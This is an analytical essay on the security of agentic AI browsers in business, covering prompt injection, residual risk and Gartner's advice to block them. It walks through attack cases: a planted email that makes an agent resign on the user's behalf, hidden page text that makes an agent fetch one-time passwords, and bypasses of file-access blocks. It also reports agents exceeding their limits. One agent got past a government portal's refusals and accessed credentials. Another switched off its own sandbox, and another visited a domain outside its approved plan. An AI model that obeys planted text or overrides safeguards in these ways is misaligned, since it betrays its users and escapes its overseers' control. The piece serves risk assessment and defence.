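# Can restrictions make agentic browsers safe enough for business use?

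## What an agentic browser does and how a web page can hijack it

An agentic browser is a web browser, or a browser extension, in which an AI model can navigate, click, type and submit on the user's behalf. Trade articles often call it an "AI browser". Two of the best-known are Comet, which the AI search company Perplexity announced in July 2025, and ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI launched that October. These browsers appeal to businesses because much office work consists of moving information from one web page to another. Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) lists filling in forms and gathering information across tabs among the chores that people want to shorten.

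The same products worry security teams. Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, recommends blocking them for now, its analyst Dennis Xu wrote in Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*. Much of the worry is that the model reads whatever a page contains, and someone other than the user may have written it.

### The sidebar and the agent

Most agentic browsers have two parts, an assistant sidebar and an agent. The sidebar is a chat panel that can read the open page, and sometimes several tabs, to summarise or compare their contents. The agent opens pages, fills in fields and presses buttons until it has finished the task or needs the user. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes Atlas in these terms, as a ChatGPT sidebar with an optional Agent Mode for tasks such as planning a trip. Vardanyan founded FillApp, which runs its own browser agent, so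 he has both relevant experience and a stake in the subject. Edge for Business, Microsoft's managed browser for companies, has one policy that turns on summaries and multi-tab reasoning and a separate policy for agentic browsing.

An agentic browser differs from three similar-looking tools. The first is a plain chatbot in an ordinary tab, which works on what the user pastes or uploads and returns text. The user carries out any further steps by hand.

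An automation script acts on websites by following steps that a person set in advance, such as opening a page, copying a cell and pressing a button. It breaks when the page layout changes, and if somebody plants a sentence on the page, the script just copies it as data. An agent chooses each step after reading the page, so it can work on unfamiliar sites, but text on those sites can also redirect it. Microsoft has announced something in between, a recorder that turns an employee's demonstrated steps into a reusable "skill" for its agent. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft EdgeにAIエージェントの新機能、複数サイトにまたがる作業を自動化* (2026), a preview should arrive by the end of 2026.

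"Secure enterprise browser" is the label most likely to confuse a buyer, because it doesn't indicate whether the browser contains an AI agent. It means a browser that a company's IT department manages centrally, with rules about which sites employees may open and what they may copy or upload. The Next Web's *Google wants Chrome to be your AI colleague* names Island and Palo Alto Networks' Prisma Access Browser as two examples. Edge for Business now has both central management and an AI agent, and Microsoft points out that its data-protection rules, such as a ban on pasting sensitive data, stay in force while the agent browses. Those rules are useful, but they don't stop the agent from following a planted instruction that it can carry out without pasting anything sensitive.

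### The working loop

Suppose an employee asks the agent to enter a shipment's weight in a supplier's web form. The request goes to the model together with the developer's standing instructions and a list of the commands the model may issue, such as click, type, scroll and navigate.

Next, the software has to turn the page into something the model can read. Sending the page's raw code works badly. On one real form, Vardanyan found that a box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" took more than 100 lines of code. One alternative is a screenshot, which suits simple layouts, but models misjudge small targets. When Vardanyan tested Atlas in October 2025, its agent sometimes needed several minutes to pick a date from a calendar whose cells were 24 pixels wide. Another option is the accessibility tree, a stripped-down outline of the page that browsers already keep for screen readers. There the weight box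 takes up only two short entries, one for the heading and one for the box, which has a reference number. Many sites label their buttons poorly, so Vardanyan's own agent combines the outline with screenshots.

The browser then sends the capture to the model, which for most of these products runs in the provider's cloud. In Computer Weekly, Xu advises assuming that any content viewed could go there, and keeping highly sensitive material out of open tabs while the sidebar or the agent is in use. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* describes an allegation, so far unproven, that Comet also transmits the full address of every page visited, even when the user has switched off access to browsing history and never opened the assistant.

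The model outputs a short structured command, such as "type this text into element 39." Ordinary software in the browser, which Vardanyan calls the execution layer, carries it out. A company or developer can also place rules at this point that apply regardless of what the model outputs. The page then changes, the software captures the new state, and the cycle starts again.

The agent keeps material from earlier rounds, in full or as a compressed history, so that it doesn't lose track of the task. A sentence from the third page it visits can therefore still affect what it does on the thirtieth.

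Agentic browsers can also make mistakes without an attacker. Xu gives the examples of forms filled in wrongly and flights booked in error. Vardanyan reports that his agent completed about 85% of the challenges in WebGames, a set of 53 browser tasks, compared with 95.7% for people. That figure is from 2025 and is for his own product, so it is a poor guide to what today's models can do.

### Why the agent has the employee's authority

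A website recognises a signed-in user by a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookie. A payroll system therefore treats the agent's click as the employee's and allows whatever it would allow the employee, so the agent can cause harm without anyone stealing a password.

Microsoft presents it as a safeguard that its agent works within the user's existing permissions and the organisation's policies, according to Mynavi News. This does limit the agent somewhat, since it cannot open a file that the employee cannot open. But an employee's permissions cover a whole job, and any one task needs only a small part of them. Browser permissions can also be broad. When someone installs OpenAI's browser extension, Chrome may request permission to read and change all data on all websites and to read browsing history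 from every signed-in device. OpenAI adds its own confirmations and site lists, so the agent may do less in practice than these permissions technically allow.

Some designs avoid using the employee's signed-in sessions. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a built-in browser that keeps its own cookies and starts without the employee's Chrome logins, and a Chrome extension that works inside the existing profile, with its signed-in sessions and open tabs. An agent that isn't signed in to any site can do far less damage. This protection is lost if the employee signs in to everything in the new browser or imports cookies and passwords from the old one. Administrators can forbid such imports, according to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*.

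### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker leaves the instructions where the agent may come across them instead of typing them into its chat box.

Hijacking works because the model receives the employee's request and the captured page as parts of one input. Developers mark which part is which and train the model to follow only the user's instructions, and most of the time it does. But it still has to infer from the language which words are instructions and which are material to work on, and a well-written passage can lead it to mistake page text for an instruction.

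OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, published on 22 December 2025, gives the clearest worked example. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for an AI model to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on that task, the agent comes across the email, its text enters the model's input, and the model treats it as a legitimate instruction. The agent then resigns in the user's name instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

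Very little in this attack looks like a break-in. The mail service delivered an email, the browser captured the screen and carried out a valid command, and the mail service accepted a message from a user who had signed in properly. The only failure was the model's choice of what to do next. The request that triggered the attack, to draft an out-of-office reply, was about as narrow as office tasks get. OpenAI warns users against much broader prompts, such as telling the agent to handle a whole inbox as it sees fit.

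OpenAI staged the attack itself, with advantages that an outsider lacks. Its engineers used reinforcement learning (repeated trial with reward for success) to train a second AI model to write injections. That model could draft an injection, test it against a simulated copy of the agent, read a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before finalizing it. Outside attackers do not see those reasoning traces. The demonstration therefore shows that a planted email could take over Atlas at the end of 2025, but not how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. It also shows how much harm a single success can cause. OpenAI says that its attacker model could steer the agent through harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps, using strategies that its human testers had not found.

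According to the same post, the agent is supposed to ask the user before taking certain actions, including sending an email, but it is unclear from the post whether the agent asked before sending the resignation. OpenAI retrained the agent against these attacks and shipped the new version to all Atlas users, but it does not expect anyone ever to solve prompt injection completely.

A web page can carry the planted text as easily as an email. Vardanyan describes a test of Comet by the security team at Brave, a rival browser maker. The testers hid instructions on a page where a person would not see them, for instance as white text on a white background. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the browser went on to take actions on other sites, including fetching one-time passwords from the user's email. Asking for a summary was enough to trigger these actions because the model that summarised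 pages could also act.

### What businesses can buy in late 2026

Product lists from 2025 are already out of date because OpenAI has discontinued Atlas, the target of the resignation attack. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* offered it to Business customers as a beta, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the day it would stop working, and *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that it is gone. Its functions are now in the ChatGPT desktop app and the Chrome extension. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, interpreted the move as a change of strategy rather than a retreat from browsing. There is also a cloud browser, which runs remotely and continues tasks in the background. The December demonstration is therefore evidence about a discontinued product, but Atlas's successors still have to read pages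 written by strangers, and OpenAI instructs desktop app users to treat website content as untrusted.

Microsoft dropped the name "Copilot Mode" in May 2026, as Business Standard's *Microsoft Edge rolls out Copilot AI update on desktop, mobile* reported, and split the mode's functions into separate controls. Agentic browsing in Edge for Business entered a limited preview the same month. On 17 November, Microsoft announced the feature's general availability through Copilot Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Another feature, still in preview, lets administrators make other companies' agents work inside Edge, each in its own window and under its own identity.

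Anthropic sells Claude in Chrome, an extension that appears in Vardanyan's 2025 paper under its earlier name, Claude for Chrome. Comet has kept its name. Google offers auto browse, a function of Gemini in Chrome, which Google Cloud has made available to eligible Workspace customers in the United States.

Default settings differ in ways a busy administrator could miss. Claude in Chrome is off by default on Anthropic's Enterprise plan but on by default on its Team plan. According to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, Chrome allows Gemini by default if nobody has set the general policy for generative AI.

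### Three kinds of restriction

A company can use an agentic browser without giving it all of an employee's authority by restricting it in three ways. Configuration means choosing which features employees get and what data the provider may keep. Access control means limiting the accounts, sites and actions open to the agent, for example by blocking every site not on an approved list. Monitoring means that a person or a logging system tracks what the agent does, with some way to approve a step beforehand or stop the task.

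All the business products above offer some mix of these restrictions, but none of the restrictions guarantees that the model will ignore a planted email. The question is whether the remaining risk is small enough for a business to accept, and for which kinds of work.

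## Residual risk: what remains when every control is on

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen controls are in place and working. One definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *residual risk* counts only responses that "have been documented and performed". The Open Source Security Foundation's *Residual Risk* also counts only implemented measures. So a company that has drafted a list of permitted sites but hasn't switched it on has not yet reduced its risk.

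Suppose an accounts clerk has an agent that can read suppliers' emails and pay invoices. With no controls, a planted email could make the agent pay a criminal. Risk managers call the risk before any controls inherent risk. If the company removes the agent's access to the payment system, a smaller risk remains. The agent could still forward an invoice to the wrong person, or an attacker could find a fault in the access rule.

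Unknown risk is risk that nobody has identified. The company still bears it, so an estimate of residual risk is likely to be too low. Accepted risk is residual risk that someone with the authority to accept it has examined and agreed to bear. Leaving an agent switched on because nobody objected doesn't count as acceptance.

### Four sources of residual risk

Hijacking by content is the best-documented source of residual risk. In August 2026, the Israeli security company Zenity presented attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Edge at the Black Hat USA conference, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that an attack on Claude in Chrome needed only one malicious email and an everyday request to summarise the inbox. According to Zenity, the attackers copied the victim's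 Gmail, shared their entire Google Drive and took over their Slack and X accounts, even with Claude in a mode in which it is supposed to ask before acting. Zenity sells protection for AI agents and gives no success rate, so its demonstrations are evidence that such attacks can happen but much weaker evidence of how often they would.

An agent can go beyond its task even when nobody has attacked it. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When it had difficulty getting the figures, it examined source code and accessed internal files and credentials.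 The portal had refused some of its requests, and the Australian prime minister said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" (Jose and Thomas, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

This case is only partly comparable to business use. It had no attacker, the task was ordinary desk research, and the agent found a way round a refusal, all of which could happen in a business. But OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model, not running a finished browser product in an employee's accounts under a company's restrictions. The damage also seems to have been slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor".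 The delay in finding and reporting the activity is perhaps more worrying for a company considering agents. The Australian government's own systems had not detected it, and OpenAI found it only in mid-August, about two months after it happened, and did not notify the government until 10 September.

Some evidence comes from products on sale. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) describes a test in which the agent listed the domains it expected to visit, got approval for that plan, and then went to a domain that wasn't in it. Borah doesn't say how often this happened, and he works for Akto, a company that sells security for AI agents.

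Another example comes from Cursor, a coding tool with a built-in browser. Researchers at Forever Security hid a command in a web page, and the agent asked the developer for permission to run it, which took one keypress to grant. Cursor's sandbox, which limits what a program can access on the computer, then blocked the command. The agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing in the page had told it to, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). Cursor has since patched the flaw.

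Agentic browsers also have ordinary software flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that the security firm Koi had found one, ShadowPrompt, in Claude's Chrome extension, which then had more than 3 million users. The extension accepted prompts from any subdomain of claude.ai. One subdomain still hosted an old version of an Arkose Labs component that checks whether visitors are human, and this version allowed an outside website to run code on that subdomain. A malicious page could therefore load the component in an invisible frame and use it to send Claude a prompt, without the victim doing anything more than visiting the page.

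The extension passed this prompt to Claude as though the user had typed it. Even a model that never obeyed text on a web page would have had no reason to refuse, so a complete solution to prompt injection would still leave flaws of this kind. Developers can repair these flaws, though. Koi reported ShadowPrompt on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic fixed the extension on 15 January. Arkose Labs repaired its component on 19 February, 16 days after Koi told it about the problem. Koi demonstrated the attack but did not report any criminal use of it.

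Borah distinguishes between bugs like this, which vendors fix, and the authority an agent carries while it works, which patches don't remove. New bugs also keep appearing. He cites ClaudeBleed, a flaw from May 2026 that let another browser extension issue commands to Claude, and says researchers got past a partial fix within a day. Forever Security found that a single local file could read the rest of the disk through the browsers built into OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's VS Code. Neither had a fix as of 29 October, according to Help Net Security. These two are coding tools, but they show that a fully updated product can still have a publicly known vulnerability.

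Sending company data to the provider's cloud creates risk even when everything works as intended, since summarising a contract puts its text on someone else's computers. The company can limit what it sends, and its agreement with the provider can limit how long the data is kept, but it still depends on the provider to honour that agreement and protect the data. The evidence of actual harm is thin. The claim in a lawsuit that Comet transmitted page addresses remains unproven. Stored conversations are worth protecting because, according to Koi, a ShadowPrompt attacker could have exported a user's chat history, although Koi's demonstration targeted a Google account.

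### Why prompt injection may never go away

The best-known argument that some of this risk is permanent comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC published it on 8 December 2025 under the name of David C, its technical director for platforms research.

The argument depends on a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack that uses SQL, a language for giving commands to a database. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type SQL and the database will run it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command first and then insert the visitor's text where the database can treat it only as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this works because SQL has a grammar, so a program can tell code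 from data. Natural language has no grammar that marks some sentences as commands and others as data.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far.
2. It therefore enforces no boundary between instructions and data.
3. Existing mitigations try to overlay this boundary on a technology that lacks it.
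4. So it may never be possible to mitigate prompt injection fully, as developers can with SQL injection.

These models produce all their output token by token, including an agent's commands to click or type, but they may still distinguish between sources of text. To continue the script of a play, for example, a model has to keep track of who is speaking.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for this kind of distinction inside models. The researchers put identical passages of web text inside the different labels that developers use for parts of the input, such as the user's request, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output. They then trained simple classifiers to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels.

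Next, they applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. On average, the classifiers gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words. So the model represents who is speaking, but this representation depends mainly on how the text sounds. The researchers found the same pattern when they labelled text written in a user's style as tool output, the form in which an agent receives a web page.

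This weakens the claim that there is "only" a next token, but it supports the claim that the model enforces no boundary. An attacker cannot change the developer's labels but can choose the style of a planted passage. In a further test, Ye and colleagues planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning. When they rephrased it to remove the characteristic style but keep the argument, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. If the labels had worked as a boundary, the style would have made no difference. They attacked models from 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

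David C's explanation for the missing boundary is also slightly off. Next-token prediction doesn't by itself rule one out, because a model could still predict tokens while a fixed rule prevented untrusted text from affecting certain decisions. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) attributes the problem to the way a model passes trusted and untrusted text through the same internal processing, with nothing unchangeable marking which is which.

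David C mentions three mitigations: detecting injections, training models to prioritize instructions, and marking which text is data. These do seem to be overlays. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes labels and written warnings as useful but says they "do not create a hard security boundary". OpenAI's retraining of Atlas against successful attacks is also an overlay, because it makes the model more likely to ignore a planted instruction but does not guarantee that it will.

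Some researchers, however, are trying to build the boundary into the model. *ResumeShield* (2026), which tests defences for AI tools that screen job applications, cites work that encodes each passage's privilege level in the model's internal representation, and work that separates instructions from data in the model's architecture. The claim about overlays is therefore too broad as a description of research. But *ResumeShield* also notes that a team using a hosted model cannot make such changes, so a company in that position has to rely on whatever boundary the provider has built.

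The conclusion is more cautious than many summaries of it. David C writes that injection "may never" be totally mitigated and that there is "a good chance" of this, which is a forecast and not a proof. Pant and colleagues, three independent researchers, claim to have an actual proof for models that process trusted and untrusted text together. Part of it concerns an ideal judge who sees one of the model's internal representations and has to say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two are equally common, the judge's lowest possible error rate is

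½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of representations are. It is 0 when the groups are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. With a TV of 0.98, the ideal judge would be wrong 1% of the time. The error reaches zero only if there is no overlap.

The overlap is easy to show for single words, since "send" starts out with the same representation whether the user or a stranger wrote it. But models also use context, and the paper assumes, without proving it, that representations that include context overlap too. The assumption is plausible given how many attacks succeed. A second limitation is that the proof concerns an unusual security property, which requires a model to make the same decisions about refusals and tool use for any two untrusted texts that mean the same thing, however they are encoded. A model could violate this property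 harmlessly, for example by refusing a request in one encoding that it would have accepted in another. I therefore think the proof is a good reason to doubt anyone who promises perfect prevention inside such a model, though it doesn't show that every model is open to a damaging hijack.

Even with all these controls on, prompt injection still differs from SQL injection, as David C's example of a recruiter shows. The recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in one of them telling the model to approve it. A database can store the CV without interpreting its text, but the model has to interpret the text to score it. Isolating the text from the model would therefore make the score useless.

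David C therefore prefers another comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. An agent in a signed-in browser fits this well because it holds the employee's authority and reads strangers' text. Engineers can normally repair a confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks no repair will remove the confusion completely.

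### What does not follow

David C writes that the risk "can't be mitigated", but then recommends several ways of mitigating it, so he seems to mean that nobody can eliminate it. The difference matters to a business because a risk that nobody can eliminate may still be very small. Under its assumptions, the formula above rules out an error of exactly zero, but it sets no minimum above zero. Measured attack success rates are the main evidence of how small the risk is in practice.

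A hijacked agent may also be unable to do serious harm. Suppose an agent reads suppliers' public price lists in a browser that is not signed in to any account, and ordinary software stops it from submitting forms or opening other sites. A planted instruction to email the customer database would fail even if the model obeyed it, because the agent has no access to the database and no way to send email. The attacker might still get the agent to report a false price, but an employee could check the price before ordering. David C recommends that designers concentrate on deterministic safeguards like these, which limit what the system can do, and advises against using a language model at all where the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

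These safeguards can fail too. Zenity found that Comet could read files on the user's computer, and Perplexity responded with a hard block on access to them. Zenity got past the block twice by writing the file's address in a different form. It also reports getting past the measures in Gemini in Chrome and Edge that stop agents from opening services running on the user's own machine. A deterministic rule holds whatever the model outputs, but only for the routes its developers anticipated. Still, a gap in a rule is an ordinary software flaw, which a developer can find and fix permanently. Removing an account from the agent's reach also leaves much less to get wrong than filtering addresses does.

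The history of SQL injection also suggests that a fixable flaw can do more damage when people leave it unfixed than a permanent flaw does when people plan around it. SQL injection had a complete fix, but attacks still peaked around 2010 because many websites hadn't adopted it. The Record names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims.

### How far the comparison with scams holds

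OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks after the NCSC. Its December 2025 post on Atlas describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). Google has also conceded that indirect injection is unsolved, according to Cyber Security 360's *Con l'architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa*. These admissions carry some weight because both companies sell agentic browsing. The comparison with scams suits them better, since scams are a risk every business already has to manage.

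The comparison between planted instructions for agents and fraudulent emails to employees holds to some extent. Both work by looking like a legitimate request, and neither requires the attacker to break any software. Companies still let staff read email, but they train them, filter messages and require a second signature on large payments, so that one deceived employee can do only limited damage. OpenAI hopes that users will eventually trust an agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague", but even such a colleague usually can't move all of a company's money alone.

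Claims that would make most people suspicious can still mislead models. When Ye and colleagues planted fake reasoning in requests, absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Agents can also remove a person's chance to notice the fraud, because they read an instruction and carry it out themselves. Zenity compares its attacks with ClickFix, a scam in which a fake error message persuades a person to paste a harmful command into their own computer. That person might stop and ask someone in IT before running it.

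Employees vary, so a message that fools one may not fool the next, but thousands of companies may use the same version of the same model. An attacker who finds a passage that works reliably against one copy can expect it to work against many others. Repairs spread just as widely. OpenAI sent its retrained model to every Atlas user, faster than any company could retrain all its staff against a new scam. But until a repair arrives, an attack that succeeds at one company could succeed at others that have given their agents similar access.

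## Acceptable risk: the case for blocking and the case for restricted use

Risk tolerance is the amount of residual risk an organisation has decided to bear for a given use. A risk is acceptable when it falls within that amount. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST adapted this from ISO Guide 73 (2009), the International Organization for Standardization's risk vocabulary, which specifies that the risk is what remains after controls are applied. Neither document sets a number. NIST says the acceptable level depends on the context and use, and leaves each organisation to set its own.

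The claim that agentic browsers are an acceptable risk is therefore incomplete, partly because someone has to be responsible for the decision. *Why CISOs Should Block AI Browsers Now (And What That Actually Means)*, by reddogsecurity, suggests that company policy should class autonomous browsing as "high-risk AI" and require sign-off from the chief information security officer (CISO). That would make the CISO responsible, but the CISO may be biased, because security chiefs are blamed for breaches and get little credit for hours saved. A sales director is likely to have the opposite incentives. Customers whose records might leak usually have no say.

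The decision also has to be about a particular use. A company could reasonably let an agent collect published hotel prices in a signed-out browser but refuse to let it edit salary records, even with the same product and settings. And the owner needs something to compare the risk with, a step that much of the argument about agentic browsers gets wrong.

### Compared with what?

One possible standard for acceptable risk is zero risk. Agentic browsers fail it, but so do ordinary browsers and email. Hardly anyone defends this standard openly, yet people rely on it when they argue that no company should use agentic browsers simply because the developer admits that prompt injection is unsolved. Gartner doesn't rely on it, since its analysts wrote that "eliminating all risks is unlikely", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. Their advice to block "for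 now" would make no sense if they required zero risk, because the block would have to be permanent.

It is fairer to compare the agent with an employee doing the same task in an ordinary browser. Employees mistype figures, fall for phishing and paste confidential text where they shouldn't, so the relevant risk is the risk the agent adds. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban*, the most detailed critique of Gartner's advice, applies this comparison to data leaks. An employee who pastes an internal document into a chatbot in another tab exposes it just as much as a built-in sidebar would.

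That is true of the one document, but the employee chose to paste it. MJ Kaufmann, an instructor with the training company O'Reilly Media, says in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* that sidebars can capture whatever is visible in an employee's open tabs and send it to an outside AI service without the employee realising. Even if the two kinds of leak are equally bad, they may differ greatly in how often they happen.

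The most useful comparison, between agents and employees on the same office task, has the least evidence behind it. Neither Gartner nor its critics offer such a measurement. The closest result so far is Vardanyan's on browser puzzles, where people did somewhat better than his agent, but it counted completed puzzles, not harm done.

If employees respond to a ban by installing agentic browsers on their own, the company has to compare restricted use with that unsanctioned use, not with a workplace free of agents. Critics of Gartner rely heavily on this argument.

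### What Gartner advised

Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts wrote Gartner's December 2025 advisory, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. According to Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’*, they defined an AI browser as one with both a sidebar and an agent, and gave Comet and Atlas as examples.

Some of the hazards they listed involve an attacker. According to Security Boulevard, they called rogue actions caused by indirect prompt injection "the primary new threat facing all agentic browsers". They also warned that an attacker could lure the browser to a phishing site, where it might give away company passwords.

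Other hazards would exist even without an attacker. The analysts described the loss of company data to the developer's cloud as "irreversible and untraceable". Faulty reasoning could lead an agent with access to purchasing tools to order the wrong supplies. Employees could also have an agent complete their compulsory security training, which would leave the company with a record of training that nobody had done. A perfect fix for prompt injection would therefore remove only part of Gartner's case.

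The analysts also cited "potential risks that are yet to be discovered" in a very new technology, according to Briefly's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner*, a digest of a Computerworld article. This concern had some basis. In November 2025, the network security company Cato Networks had already described HashJack, an attack that puts instructions for the AI model into the address of a genuine website. Xu also notes in Computer Weekly that researchers found a critical vulnerability in Atlas within days of its launch.

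The argument from these hazards to a block needs three premises. The best known is that default settings favour user experience over security. That alone would only justify changing the settings. It becomes a reason to block when combined with another premise, that companies couldn't yet manage the settings centrally. The analysts wrote that sidebars raise the risk of exposure "unless security and privacy settings are deliberately hardened and centrally managed". Xu advised teaching pilot users to change their own settings until central management arrived, but this is a weak control because it depends on every employee remembering to do it.

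The third premise is that the safeguards were unproven. Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes the analysts' estimate that even understanding the risks will take "years, not months". The analysts concluded that CISOs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future".

They did not mean that every company should block for the same length of time. Organisations with a low risk tolerance "may need to block AI browsers for the longer term", they wrote, because agents will go on making mistakes. This implies that others could start earlier. Xu's article sets out what a company should do if it runs a pilot:

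- Review the security of the AI service behind the browser, and block the browser if the review finds it inadequate.
- Prefer a supplier the company already trusts with its data. Xu's example is Edge, for companies that keep sensitive data in Microsoft 365.
- Choose users who understand AI well, and give them only low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data or critical applications.
- Have those users watch the agent closely and stop it as soon as it behaves oddly.
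- Turn off data retention, so that the provider can't use the company's searches to improve its models, and delete stored histories regularly.
- Decide deliberately whether the browser may connect to company email or other business applications.
- Update the acceptable-use policy to name forbidden uses, such as completing security training.

Several security specialists thought parts of this were too weak. Will Tran of Spin.AI, which sells security for cloud software, told TechNewsWorld that reviewing the AI service would be "extremely challenging" because vendors won't let customers inspect a model's workings. Akhil Verghese of the AI consultancy Krazimo added that terms of service may change after the review. They are right that a review can't establish how a model will respond to a planted instruction, but it can still establish how long the provider keeps data and who may see it.

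Erich Kron of the training provider KnowBe4 doubted that employees would remember a single warning about open tabs. Lionel Litty of the browser security company Menlo Security wanted firmer limits, even for a browser from a trusted vendor. He would restrict the sites it can reach, apply strict data loss prevention (software that inspects outgoing data and blocks forbidden transfers) and scan its downloads. All of these people work for companies that sell products or services in this field. But Litty's objection holds whether or not a company buys from Menlo, and he identifies the main gap in Gartner's conditions, which rely heavily on pilot users behaving well.

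### Whether Gartner changed its advice in 2026

An article by Xu soon repeated Gartner's advice to block AI browsers for now and pilot them later. The Japanese site @IT published a translation, *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由* (Xu, 2026), in February 2026, and a note at the end gives January 2026 as the date of writing.

There is no public sign that Gartner has withdrawn the advisory. Gartner's *Corrections 2026* (2026) lists the reports that the firm has corrected, retracted or republished, and its entries from late January to the end of July don't include the advisory. This is fairly weak evidence, because if Gartner's analysts had changed their minds, they could have said so in a new report for paying clients, which wouldn't count as a correction.

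Gartner's other statements in 2026 focus more on controlling agents than on refusing them. According to Gartner's (2026) summary of its June security conference, Xu recommended securing the agents that businesses build or adopt by filtering every input before it reaches the model and continuously checking how each agent is set up. Watts listed prompt injection among four threats where attackers have a significant advantage. In the opening keynote, their colleague Leigh McMullen argued that "resilience, not prevention" is the strategy companies can win with, meaning that they should limit the damage from attacks and recover quickly. He was talking about cyberattacks in general, but his advice is hard to reconcile with a long block on agentic browsers, which relies entirely on prevention.

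Mirolyubov and Watts also co-wrote a February guide to secure enterprise browsers, which are centrally managed. According to Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Gartner Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers*, a promotional page from a company that makes one, Gartner expects 25% of organisations to add such a browser to their remote-access tools by 2028, up from about 10%. The page includes Gartner's notice that its publications are opinions, not statements of fact. Gartner's advice to block is also opinion, and it deserves weight as expert judgement but not as a measurement of the risk.

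The premise about central management has weakened most, because Edge for Business and OpenAI's business plans now give administrators controls that Comet and Atlas users mostly lacked in 2025. Defaults still vary between products and between plans for the same product. The premise that safeguards are unproven looks strongest, given Zenity's demonstrations in August 2026.

A company also can't treat its decision about one product as permanent. OpenAI gave Atlas users about 30 days' notice before the browser stopped working, warned against continuing to use a browser that might no longer get security updates, and told administrators to revise their internal guidance. A company that had approved Atlas, or blocked it by name, then had to decide whether to allow an extension and a desktop app.

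### The case against a ban

Later articles echo Javvad Malik, also of KnowBe4, more than any other critic. "Blanket bans are rarely sustainable long-term strategies", he told Infosecurity Magazine. He prefers that companies assess the risks of the specific AI services behind these browsers, so that they can adopt them in a measured way and keep oversight. KnowBe4 sells security awareness training, which companies have more reason to buy if they let staff use risky tools than if they forbid them.

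Malik's position is closer to Gartner's than the headlines suggest. Both hold that the risks are poorly understood and that defaults favour convenience, and both recommend the same review of AI services. They differ mainly on what a company should do while it is still learning about the risks. Gartner would block the browser until there is good evidence that it is safe, while Malik would allow uses that have been assessed.

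Security Boulevard argues more broadly that a ban will fail because employees "always find workarounds". It predicts that anyone who wants to automate compulsory training will find or build a tool for it, whether or not IT has blocked Comet. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security, which sells protection against bots, told TechNewsWorld that one likely route is for employees to try an agentic browser at home, get used to it, and bring it into work through personal devices or synchronised browser settings.

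In October 2025, the month Atlas launched, the data security company Cyberhaven found that 27.7% of organisations had at least one user with Atlas installed, and that in some companies up to 10% of employees were actively using it. Adoption was highest in technology (67%), pharmaceuticals (50%) and finance (40%), all industries where a leak could be especially damaging.

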